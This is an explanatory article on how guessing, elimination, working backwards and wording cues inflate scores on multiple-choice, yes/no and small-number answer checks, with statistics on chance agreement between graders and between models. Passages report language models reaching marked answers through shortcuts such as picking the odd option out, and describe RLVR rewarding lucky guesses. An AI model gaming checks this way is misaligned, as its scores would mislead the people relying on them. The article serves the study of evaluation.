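# Guessing and chance agreement in multiple-choice, yes/no and small-number answer checks

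## What it means for a check to be guessable

An automatic answer check is a program that marks a response by comparing it with a stored answer, called the *key*. Schools, licensing bodies and developers of language models (the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT) use these checks because a program can mark thousands of responses in seconds, all by the same standard. A respondent, whether a person or a model, gets credit if the response agrees with the key and otherwise gets none.

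The comparison is usually simple. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) asked language models to put their final answer in a marked box at the end of their reasoning, and a short search pattern extracted the box's contents. For a lettered question, the program compared the model's letter with the correct one. For a number, it rounded the correct answer to as many significant figures as the model had given and tested whether the two were equal. For a formula, an algebra package simplified the expression and tested whether it was equivalent to the correct answer.

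Any of these steps can go wrong, for instance when a model leaves out the box. Even when every step works, a correct mark shows only that the response agrees with the key, not how the respondent reached it. Someone who works out the problem gets the same mark as someone who picks the same letter by tossing a coin.

A *false positive* is credit that a response did not earn. A check's *guessability* is the score a respondent can reach without solving the task that the check stands for. It depends on how many answers are possible and how many of them the respondent sees. Better software for comparing answers does not reduce it, since the comparison was already right.

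### One question in four formats

A rectangular garden covers 40 square metres and is 3 metres longer than it is wide. How wide is it? If the width is *w* metres, then *w*(*w* + 3) = 40, which rearranges to (*w* − 5)(*w* + 8) = 0. A width cannot be negative, so the garden is 5 metres wide and 8 metres long. An examiner could ask for the width in at least four ways.

| Format | What follows the description of the garden | Key | Chance rate |
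| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | How wide is it? A. 4 metres; B. 5 metres; C. 8 metres; D. 10 metres | B | 1 in 4 |
| Yes/no | Is it 5 metres wide? | Yes | 1 in 2 |
| Small whole number | How many metres wide is it? Give a whole number from 1 to 10. | 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Free-form | How wide is it? | 5 metres, in any wording | No fixed value |

In the multiple-choice version, the *stem* is the question without its options, here the description of the garden and the words "How wide is it?". One of the four options is the key, the correct answer. The other three are *distractors*, or wrong options, and a good distractor matches the result of a particular mistake. Eight metres is the length of the garden, and also the answer a student gets by dropping the minus sign from the second root. Four and ten multiply to 40, so a student who forgot the extra 3 metres may choose either one.

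The *chance rate* in the last column is the expected score of a respondent who picks uniformly at random among the possible answers. The next section gives the arithmetic for whole tests.

The yes/no version hides more errors than its chance rate suggests. If the question is changed to "Is it 8 metres wide?", the correct answer is no. A student who wrongly calculated a width of 4 metres will answer no and get full credit, as will a student who calculated any other wrong width except 8 metres.

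The difficulty with a free-form answer, which the respondent produces without seeing any options, is marking it. "5 m", "five metres" and "500 cm" are all correct, but a program that compares strings of characters will accept at most one of them. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe marking as deciding whether a response *R* belongs to *A<sub>Q</sub>*, the set of all correct answers to a question *Q*. This is hard when the set is too large to list. Rule-based programs can do it for much of mathematics by testing whether two expressions are equal, but they mostly cannot do it for ordinary prose, where the same answer can be worded in many ways.

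Multiple choice avoids the problem by picking a single correct answer *a* and showing it to the respondent among *n* wrong ones. The check then only has to test whether the chosen option is *a*. But the respondent can now see the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues describe this as a shift from generating a correct response to separating it from incorrect choices.

How easy an answer is to guess depends on the number of plausible answers as well as the format. Even when a question about a garden's width lists no options, someone who says "5 metres" because gardens tend to be a few metres wide has a fair chance of being right. That chance nearly vanishes if the question asks for the width, to the nearest centimetre, of a garden that covers 41.7 square metres.

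### Five routes to the right answer

A respondent who answers B to the multiple-choice garden question could have reached that answer in five ways, and may well have mixed them.

The respondent may have solved the problem by setting up the equation, finding 5, and looking for it in the list. This method is possible in all four formats, and it is the one the examiner intended.

A respondent can also answer correctly by guessing blindly, without using the stem or the options. Over many questions, blind guessing scores only the chance rate.

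*Elimination* means discarding options known or suspected to be wrong and choosing among the rest. A square with sides of 8 metres covers 64 square metres, so a garden 8 or 10 metres wide is too big. That leaves 4 and 5, and a coin toss between them is right half the time. The same reasoning helps less in the whole-number version, where it leaves the numbers from 1 to 6. The respondent deserves some credit for knowing something about areas, but the mark overstates that knowledge by implying that the respondent could find the width.

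A respondent who works backwards starts by testing the options. A garden 4 metres wide would be 7 metres long and cover 28 square metres, which is too small. One 5 metres wide would be 8 metres long and cover the required 40, so the respondent stops there without writing an equation. Raman and colleagues call this kind of tactic "plug-and-chug". They also looked for a looser version, in which a model reasons to an answer that is not on the list and then picks the closest option. A student who makes a mistake, gets 5.3 metres and chooses B is doing the same thing.

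Is working backwards a way of guessing at all? The respondent who multiplied 5 by 8 has, after all, proved that 5 is correct. The answer depends on what the check stands for. If the real task is to choose among candidates that someone else supplies, then testing the candidates is the task, and credit for it is fair. If the real task is to come up with the answer, the options did part of the work. For language models the second case is much the commoner. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, in which queries in the style of multiple choice made up only 7.2% of the tasks. (A respondent to the free-form version can still try 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. But those candidates are the respondent's own, and it seems reasonable to count this as slow solving.)

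The last route uses cues in the options' wording and needs no knowledge of gardens. If the examiner had typed option B as "5 metres, which makes the length 8 metres" and left the distractors at two words each, someone who had not read the stem might still pick B, because it looks like the option the examiner wrote most carefully. Published benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models, have had weaknesses of this kind. One of them, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Chandak and colleagues describe how two researchers, Turner and Kurzeja, reached high accuracy on its four-option questions by picking the odd one out, without looking at the question. The benchmark's makers then released a version with only one wrong option per question, which removes the odd one out but raises the chance rate from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2.

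The mark alone rarely shows how a respondent reached an answer. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question. The model DeepSeek v3 chose the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it saw the question without the options. They suggest that the model "perhaps" used a shortcut such as picking the odd one out. Elimination or a lucky guess would have produced the same letter.

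Researchers can narrow down how a respondent reached an answer by removing either the stem or the options. Without the stem, the respondent cannot solve the problem or test the options against it, unless the options give the question away. Removing the options prevents the respondent from eliminating some of them, working backwards from them or using cues in their wording. Most experiments on guessability use one of these two changes.

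### Why benchmarks use multiple choice, and where it stands in 2026

Multiple-choice tests are much older than language models. Benjamin D. Wood, an assistant of the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, developed the format, and it spread in the middle of the twentieth century, when scanners and data-processing machines could read the answer sheets. Researchers in machine reading comprehension adopted it for much the same reason. Raman and colleagues trace its use there to MCTest, a 2013 set of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. By using a fixed set of labels, its makers avoided the ambiguity of free text, and the format was familiar from school. Larger collections followed, including MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

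Multiple choice stayed in use because it is cheap and objective to mark. Human experts can mark free-form answers, but Chandak and colleagues judge them too slow and expensive for the number of evaluations that developers now run. A language model that marks without seeing the correct answer makes errors of its own. Chandak and colleagues prefer answer matching, in which a language model compares the free-form answer with a reference, but they say it has become good enough only recently. Marking a multiple-choice answer only requires checking whether the chosen letter is correct, which leaves little room for dispute.

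Multiple-choice tests became common in evaluations of language models. Raman and colleagues found that they made up three of the four datasets in OpenAI's 2024 post on its o1-preview model and 66% of the tasks in Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1. The share was 32% in HELM, a broad academic test suite.

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions in advanced biology, chemistry and physics, still appears in model releases in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives it a score of 96.0%. The five other models in the same table score between 92.6% (Claude Fable 5) and 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The spread across all six is 3.4 percentage points, or about seven questions. Blind guessing, with a chance rate of 25%, cannot explain scores this high. The scores don't show whether the other routes contributed, and because the models are only a few questions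 apart, even a small effect could change their order.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models and combines the results in a widely quoted index, has moved away from multiple choice. In January 2026, The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...* that the company had removed MMLU-Pro from the index. By late October, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, listed both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations". None of the nine evaluations in version 5.0 of the index uses multiple choice. Models edit code, work in a terminal, produce files or write open answers. For one of the nine, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, a language model checks whether the open answer matches the reference. The company still runs MMMU-Pro, a visual test with ten options per question,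 outside the index.

OpenAI's publicity may be moving the same way. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, lists nine evaluations from the benchmark graphs in OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of GPT-6.2. GPQA Diamond is not among them, though OpenAI may have published other scores outside the graphs.

### The same check as a score and as a reward

Developers use answer checks for two purposes. In an evaluation, they run a finished model on a set of questions and report the share it got right. False positives make that figure too high, but the model stays as it was, and a reader who knows roughly how guessable the test is can allow for it. The order of the models may even survive. Chandak and colleagues accept that in principle a flawed method can still rank models well, which it would do if all of them gained about equally from the flaw. (They go on to report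 that in practice the rankings changed with the method.)

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by having it answer a question many times, computing a reward for each answer with a program like those described above, and making whatever preceded the rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, reinforces the answers that score above the average of their group. Suppose a model attempts the multiple-choice garden question eight times. Two attempts solve the equation, a third rules out 8 and 10 and guesses 5, and the other five are wrong. All three correct attempts receive the same reward, so the update reinforces the guess between 4 and 5 as well as the algebra.

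## How much chance alone can score

The simplest account of guessing sorts the questions on a test into two groups. On some of them the respondent knows the answer, and on the rest the respondent guesses blindly. Let *a* be the share of questions the respondent knows and *g* the chance that a guess is right. The respondent earns full credit on the known questions and a fraction *g* of the credit on the others, so

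accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*

With *k* options and blind guessing, the chance of guessing correctly, *g*, is 1/*k*. Someone who knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest should therefore score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

The formula also runs backwards, from a score to the knowledge behind it. Subtracting *g* from both sides leaves accuracy − *g* = *a*(1 − *g*), and so

*a* = (accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

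Here is what a score of 60% implies for different numbers of possible answers.

| Possible answers | Chance of a lucky guess | Share of questions known | Share of correct answers that were guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (yes/no) | 50% | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 22% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 56% | 7% |

A respondent who gets 60 questions right on a four-option test of 100 knows about 47 answers, guesses on the other 53 and gets about 13 of those right, so about 22% of the correct answers are luck. On a yes/no test, the same score means knowing 20 answers and guessing 40 of the other 80 correctly, so two thirds of the correct answers are luck.

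Examiners have long used an equivalent rule called the *correction for guessing*, which subtracts *W*/(*k* − 1) from the number of right answers *R*, where *W* is the number of wrong answers and *k* is the number of options. With four options, blind guessing produces on average three wrong answers for every right one, so three wrong answers suggest that one right answer was lucky. A respondent with 60 right and 40 wrong gets 60 − 40/3, or about 47, as before. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the rule to a 1924 publication by Holzinger and identifies it as one of 21 scoring methods for questions with a single correct option.

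If everyone answers every question, the correction changes nobody's rank, because it moves all the scores along a straight line. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, confirmed this with simulated five-option medical examinations. They scored the same responses with no penalty, with the correction, and with a full point off for each wrong answer. Once they had moved the pass mark to match each scale, the same examinees passed under all three rules. (Real examinees may behave differently when wrong answers cost them points, which a simulation of this kind leaves out.)

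The correction matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options. A 5-point gain in raw score corresponds to a 10-point gain in *a* on a yes/no test, but to a gain of less than 6 points on a ten-option test.

### When guesses are not blind

The know-or-guess model leaves out partial knowledge, and Pink and colleagues warn that its knowledge parameter does not directly measure competence. Kanzow and colleagues think most examinees probably know something about most questions and make informed guesses.

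Elimination raises *g*. A respondent who correctly discards *r* of the *k* options has a 1/(*k* − *r*) chance of guessing correctly from the rest, so ruling out 8 and 10 metres in the garden question raises *g* from a quarter to a half. Someone who can do this on every question but can never find the answer outright has an expected score of 50%. The correction still uses a quarter for *g*, so it gives *a* as 33%, although this person knows none of the answers.

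Misconceptions bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A student who drops a minus sign and finds 8 metres among the options will choose it confidently, and so has no chance of guessing correctly. If *m* is the share of questions on which the respondent holds such a mistaken belief, accuracy becomes *a* + (1 − *a* − *m*)*g*, and the correction underestimates *a* by *mg*/(1 − *g*). With four options, a respondent who knows 40% of the answers, is misled on 30% and guesses on 30% will score 47.5%. The correction gives 30%, which is 10 points too low.

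Both errors can occur on the same test, even for the same respondent. They may partly cancel, and a reader could not tell this from the total score.

### Uneven answer keys

A respondent can score higher by guessing when the correct answer is in some positions more often than others. Suppose the correct answers on a four-option test are A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. A respondent who has noticed this can score 40% by always answering A.

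In general, if answer *i* is correct with frequency *p<sub>i</sub>* and a guesser gives it with frequency *q<sub>i</sub>*, the guesser's expected score is the sum of the products *p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>*. Three ways of guessing on this test compare as follows.

| How the respondent guesses | Calculation | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0.4 × 1 | 40% |
| In proportion to the frequencies | 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 30% |
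| Uniformly at random | (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 0.25 | 25% |

A respondent who doesn't read the questions scores best by always giving the most common answer in the key. Matching the key's frequencies scores lower when the key is uneven, because some guesses go to the rarer answers. Uniform guessing among four options scores 25% on average however uneven the key is, so the chance rate alone doesn't show that an uneven key allows a higher score without reading the questions.

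A test's makers can fix a multiple-choice key that favors some letters by shuffling the options, since the letters have no meaning, but they can't do this with yes/no or numerical answers. If 70% of the correct answers on a yes/no test are "yes", a program that prints "yes" every time scores 70%. The test's makers can balance the questions, or at least report the score from always giving the most common answer beside the results. Small whole-number answers need the same precaution, because a set of counting problems may well have more answers of 2 than of 9.

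### Repeated attempts

Some tests give credit if any one of several attempts is right. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup> if they are independent, so a guesser succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Someone who guesses at random among four options on each of eight tries has a 1 − 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 90%, chance of being right at least once. The chance is 99.6% for a yes/no question, 57% for a question with ten possible answers, and less than 1% for a question whose answer could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000.

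The average score over the eight attempts is still 25% on the four-option test, but the share of questions with at least one success rises to 90%, which a reader could easily mistake for ability. The same arithmetic applies when a model in training attempts a four-option question eight times, as in the garden example. Blind guessing would earn it at least one reward about nine times in ten.

How much repeated guessing helps depends on whether the guesses are independent. A model that gives the same wrong letter eight times gains nothing from the extra tries. With four options, a model that is told when it is wrong and never repeats an answer is certain to reach the key by its fourth attempt.

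### Luck on a 198-question test

A blind guesser would average 49.5 right answers on the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, with a standard deviation of √(198 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. Roughly 95% of blind guessers would therefore score between 19% and 31%, so a score of 29% is not good evidence that a model does better than guessing.

For a respondent whose underlying accuracy is 60%, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 198), or 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. Correcting for guessing divides this margin by 1 − *g*, which widens it. The estimate that the respondent knows 47% of the answers could therefore be off by 9 points either way. On a yes/no test of the same length, the estimate of 20% could be off by 14.

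These margins include the luck of which questions are on the test. If the same respondent took the same 198 questions twice, knowing 92 of them each time, only the guesses on the other 106 would vary. The score would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 right answers, or 2.3 percentage points. This shrinks as scores rise, because fewer questions are left to guess on. At the 96% reported for GPT-6 Astra, the know-or-guess model implies only 10 or 11 guesses, with a standard deviation of 1.4 right answers, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models that are one question apart.

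Pink and colleagues simulated how such luck affects who passes a five-option examination, running cohorts of 1,000 examinees 10,000 times at each level of knowledge. The pass mark was 60%, which corresponds to knowing half the answers and guessing the rest. With 200 questions, examinees who knew 45% of the answers passed 14% of the time, and those who knew 40% passed 1.4% of the time. With ten questions, examinees who knew 45% passed more often than they failed, even though they needed six right answers and their expected score was 5.6.

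### The guessing parameter in item response theory

Testing bodies can estimate the effect of guessing from data, without assuming that it equals 1/*k*. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind examinations such as the Graduate Record Examination, describes each question by a curve that relates a respondent's ability, *θ*, to the probability of a correct answer. In the three-parameter model the curve is

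*P*(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−*d*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

The parameter *b* is the question's difficulty, and *d* controls how steeply the probability rises with ability. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the level at which the curve flattens for the weakest respondents. The equation has the same form as the know-or-guess model, with *c* in place of *g* and an S-shaped function of ability in place of *a*. When ability equals difficulty, that function is one half, so a question with *c* = 0.25 has a success rate of 62.5%.

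Statisticians estimate *c* from real responses, so it can differ from the chance rate. If one of four options is absurd, even the weakest respondents will discard it, and the estimate will be closer to a third than a quarter. But each question has only one *c* for respondents of every ability, so it covers only the elimination that everybody can do. If middling respondents can rule out two distractors and weak ones can rule out none, the middling group's extra success shows up as an easier question or a different slope.

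Supporters of the simpler Rasch model leave *c* out. They treat guessing as random noise, which should leave the order of respondents unchanged if the test is long enough. This is reasonable for blind guessing but harder to defend when some respondents are better than others at using the options to improve their guesses.

### Changing the number of options: ArchitectureIQ

The know-or-guess model predicts how accuracy falls as a test offers more options. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked this prediction on language models in *ArchitectureIQ*. Each question describes an artificial dataset and several recipes for training a neural network on it, and asks which recipe will work best. To find the correct answer, they ran every recipe ten times from different random starting points. They kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every other recipe's best run.

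Ren and colleagues' main benchmark has 500 questions with three options each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 76.4%. For the scaling test, they rebuilt questions with two, three, five and ten options, and added the trivial case of a single option. They then fitted *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*, where *k* is the number of options, to the accuracies of four models. The curve accounted for at least 94% of the variation in each model's accuracy (*R*² ≥ 0.94). They propose *a*, the accuracy a model would approach with a very large number of options, as a better measure of its judgement than its three-option score.

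This is useful evidence that the formula describes the general shape of the decline, but much weaker evidence that the models either know an answer or guess blindly. The single-option point provides no evidence on the latter, since every respondent scores 100% on it and the formula gives 100% for any *a*. Including it still makes the fit look better, because it lies far from the other points and the curve must pass through it.

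To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a respondent knows half the answers. On the other half, it rules out each wrong option with probability 0.3, never rules out the correct one, and picks at random from the options that remain. The table compares its expected accuracy with the closest know-or-guess curve.

| Options | Respondent who sometimes eliminates | Fitted know-or-guess curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
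| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| 10 | 57.1% | 60.6% |

The curve fits with an *R*² of 0.97 and gives an *a* of 56% when the respondent knows 50%. Without the single-option point, *R*² drops to 0.90. The curve can therefore fit well even when there is a fair amount of elimination, and the fitted *a* will include some of its effect.

The wrong answers would better show whether a respondent guessed blindly or first eliminated some options. If it guessed blindly, its errors should be spread evenly over the distractors, and a second guess after a wrong first one should succeed one time in *k* − 1. If it eliminated some options, its errors should cluster on the more plausible distractors, and its second guesses should succeed more often.

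Another experiment by Ren and colleagues comes closer to detecting elimination directly. They made 25 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair have the same three recipes but different datasets, and a different recipe wins on each dataset. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe for both questions in all 25 pairs. In 24 pairs that recipe was the winner for one of the questions, so the model scored 24 out of 50, or 48%. If it had chosen one recipe per pair at random, it would have picked one of the two winners in only about 17 pairs.

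Claude Opus 5 seems to have ruled out the recipe that wins on neither dataset, then guessed which of the other two suited the dataset in front of it. Ren and colleagues correct for guessing with the formula (3 × accuracy − 1)/2, which gives Opus 5 a judgement score of 0.22. Partial knowledge of nearly all the questions describes this result better than full knowledge of 22% of them, which is what the score would mean under the know-or-guess model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 0.28, but got both sides right in only 12% of pairs, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing.

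### Chance agreement between two graders

Researchers often judge an automatic check by how often it agrees with a human grader, but two graders who mark responses without reading them will still agree some of the time. If one uses mark *i* with frequency *p<sub>i</sub>* and the other with frequency *q<sub>i</sub>*, their expected agreement is the sum of the products *p<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>*, the same sum that gave a guesser's score against an uneven key.

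Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both subtract this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divide by the most that the graders could have achieved beyond chance:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For both kappa and pi, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa calculates the expected agreement from each grader's own frequencies. Pi averages the two graders' frequencies and squares the averages, as though both graders were drawing marks from one common pool.

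The five cases below are hypothetical examples from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), presented here as two graders, A and B, marking 100 responses correct or wrong. The kappa values come from the paper, and the pi values follow from the same counts.

| Case | Both mark correct | Only A marks correct | Only B marks correct | Both mark wrong | Agreement | Kappa | Pi |
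| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mostly correct | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Nearly all correct | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Similar pass rates | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Different pass rates | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.19 |

In the "mostly correct" case, A marks 90 responses correct and B marks 85. By chance, they would both say "correct" on 0.90 × 0.85 of the responses and both say "wrong" on 0.10 × 0.15, for a total chance agreement of 78%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or 0.32. For pi, the average rate of "correct" is 87.5%, so chance agreement is 0.875² + 0.125², or 78.1%.

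These graders agree as often as those in the "even split" case, yet their kappa is less than half as large. In the "nearly all correct" case, agreement rises to 90% and kappa falls below zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When one answer dominates, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can bring observed agreement down to the same level. In simulations reported in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect became visible once one category made up more than 60% of cases. It will often affect graders of a strong language model, because most of the model's answers are correct.

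Several alternatives avoid the paradox. AC1 is based on the assumption that chance agreement shrinks as one answer comes to dominate, and it gives 0.89 in the "nearly all correct" case. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which gives about 0.90. These figures seem more natural given 90% agreement, but they can be too generous. If one grader marks every response correct without reading it and a careful grader marks 95 of 100 correct, they agree on 95%. Kappa is then 0, which is fair because the careless grader has told us nothing, but AC1 and the B-statistic are both about 0.95.

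When one mark is much more common than the other, a low kappa is a warning that the graders have not shown they can recognise the rarer mark. It does not show that they usually disagree. Publishing the four counts lets readers tell these two problems apart.

The last two rows of the table show how kappa and pi differ. Both pairs of graders agree on 60% of responses. In the "different pass rates" case, A passes twice as many responses as B, and kappa is twice as high as for the graders with similar rates. Kappa's chance agreement is lower when graders' pass rates differ, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. Pi rises much less, which makes it the better choice for testing an automatic check that may be too lenient. Chandak and colleagues use pi to compare automatic grading methods.

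### Chance agreement between two solvers

People may also compare two models' answers, for example when no key exists and they hope that agreement is a sign that the answers are correct. If two models with accuracies *u* and *v* succeed independently, both will be right on a share *uv* of the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models with 90% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 81% of questions. For models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

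Kappa and pi don't suit this comparison when the questions are multiple choice, because both need categories with a stable meaning, and option A on one question is unrelated to option A on the next. Shuffling the options would change how often each model answers A without changing the models. An earlier measure, error consistency, avoids this problem by recording only whether each model was right or wrong. But it counts two different wrong answers as an agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways appear identical.

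Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which starts from the correct answer on each question. It assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With *k* options per question, the expected agreement is

*uv* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*) / (*k* − 1)

The rest of the calculation follows the same pattern as kappa. For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full version replaces each model's single answer with the probabilities it gives to all the options. Otherwise, two models that are almost evenly split between A and B would count as disagreeing completely if one leaned slightly towards A and the other towards B.

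The same formula shows how strongly agreement between models indicates a correct answer. Two independent models with 60% accuracy are both right on 36% of four-option questions and share a wrong answer on 5.3%, so when they agree, they are right 87% of the time. On yes/no questions, the models always agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 52% of questions and are right on only 69% of those.

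A tempting distractor can make a four-option question behave much like a yes/no question. If both models choose the same distractor whenever they are wrong, an answer they agree on is correct only 69% of the time, as in the yes/no case. CAPA would be about 0.18, even though whether one model is right is still independent of whether the other is. A positive CAPA can therefore come from how the options are written as well as from similarity between the models.

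Goel and colleagues measured CAPA among 130 language models from a public leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro and a second collection of difficult tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher CAPA values, meaning their mistakes overlapped more than their accuracy alone would explain. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so difficulty does not seem to account for the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the study does not establish a cause. But if the pattern holds for newer systems, agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent.

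## What studies of human examinations found

Blind guessing gives the same average score whoever does it. Researchers have to study real respondents to find out how much higher they can score without solving the task. For most of the history of multiple choice, those respondents were people.

### Reading tests without the passage

If multiple-choice reading comprehension questions test understanding of a passage, examinees who haven't seen the passage should mostly have to guess. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, tested this with questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. In two experiments, 197 college students answered the questions without the passages and scored well above chance.

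People with higher verbal SAT scores did better even without the passages, and the questions that examinees normally find hard tended to be hard without the passages too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the test depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages.

The experiments show that people could earn credit without reading the passage. They are weaker evidence about how students earn credit when they have the passage, since a student who could have guessed an answer may still look it up. The correlations don't settle this, because a wide vocabulary would help with both versions of the test.

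Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the 1994 SAT, but without the passages. They then asked the students what strategies they had used. The students most often mentioned choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions and working out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions. These strategies also succeeded more often than the others.

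If one question asks why the author objects to a dam and another asks what the villagers stand to lose, a student who reads both can guess that the passage is about a dam that threatens a village, and discard an option in which the author praises the engineers. Freedle and Kostin (1996) examined this influence of one question on another in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, when they reanalysed the studies critical of the SAT. They had already disputed the criticism in a 1994 commentary. In a reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the critics pointed again to the high correlation between scores with and without the passages.

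The two sides disagree partly about what the test is meant to measure. Reconstructing a theme from scattered questions takes verbal skill, so the score still gives some information about the student's verbal ability. But nobody can understand a passage they have not seen, so if a correct answer is supposed to show that the student understood this passage, the credit is a false positive even when the answer took skill.

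Education Week (1994) reported that Powers and Wilson's 350 high school juniors beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had taken the new test with its passages in a trial. The gap in the share of correct answers reached 21 percentage points on some questions. The comparison probably understates how much the passages help, because the juniors were chosen for their verbal ability and the other group was not described that way.

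The problem remained in the revised test. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reports a comparison of two parallel forms of the test, with and without the passages. Examinees without the passages did much better than chance, and the researchers classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

Test makers can write questions that are hard to answer without reading the passage. *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-tracking recordings of people reading German texts, includes four-option questions that were also given online to people who had not seen the texts. Graduates and non-graduates alike scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, significantly below people who had read the texts. High scores without the passage are therefore a fault of particular questions, which test makers can detect by trying the questions out on people who haven't read it.

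### Test-wiseness

Even when a question stands alone, its wording may reveal the answer. *Test-wiseness* is the ability to use features of a test, or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*, a study of English listening tests, quotes the standard definition, which Millman, Bishop and Ebel gave in 1965. The skill is separate from knowledge of the subject, so a test-wise student can outscore an equally knowledgeable student who is less test-wise.

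Many of the cues come from how people write questions. An author who wants the correct answer to be indisputable adds qualifications to it, which makes it the longest option. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, both novice and experienced examiners make this mistake. Absolute words such as "always" and "never" usually mark a statement as false. If the last option is "all of the above", a student who recognises two correct options can choose it without knowing anything about the third, and a student who spots one false option can rule out that last option.

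*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* gives a medical example of a logical cue. A question asks what a blood test will show in a drowsy, dehydrated patient, and the options are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, normal blood sugar, low calcium and metabolic alkalosis. Any patient's blood sugar must be low, high or normal, so one of the first three options must be true. A student who notices this can discard the other two and raise the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 33% with no medical knowledge.

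Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, gave seventh-grade students a test of deliberately faulty questions. The students' comments showed that they were quite proficient at working out answers from secondary clues. Teachers' comments suggested that they didn't know they were supplying such clues.

*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-question tests designed to measure test-wiseness directly. They covered six kinds of cue, including option length, words shared by the stem and an option, and answers given away by other questions. The 39 entering medical students who took them averaged 64.1% and 65.7%. The correlation between their scores on the two tests was 0.68, which suggests a fairly stable skill rather than luck. But the sample was small, and entering medical students have had more practice at examinations than most people.

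Real examinations contain fewer cues than tests built to measure test-wiseness. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* reports that always choosing the longest option scores 34.6% on 839 four-option questions from Spanish examinations for specialist training, compared with a chance rate of 25%. On the medical examination alone, it scores 39.4%. A statistical model that also used absolute words and overlap with the stem scored no better overall (34.4%), so nearly all the benefit came from length.

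If someone knows half the answers and picks the longest option on the rest, a 34.6% success rate would raise their expected score from 62.5% with random guessing to 67.3%, assuming the cue works equally well on the questions they don't know. The gain is modest but enough to move a candidate across a pass mark.

*Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* compares average scores on questions with and without each of ten flaws. Five of the comparisons were statistically significant.

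| Feature of the question | Average score with it | Average score without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest option is correct | 66.2% | 61.9% |
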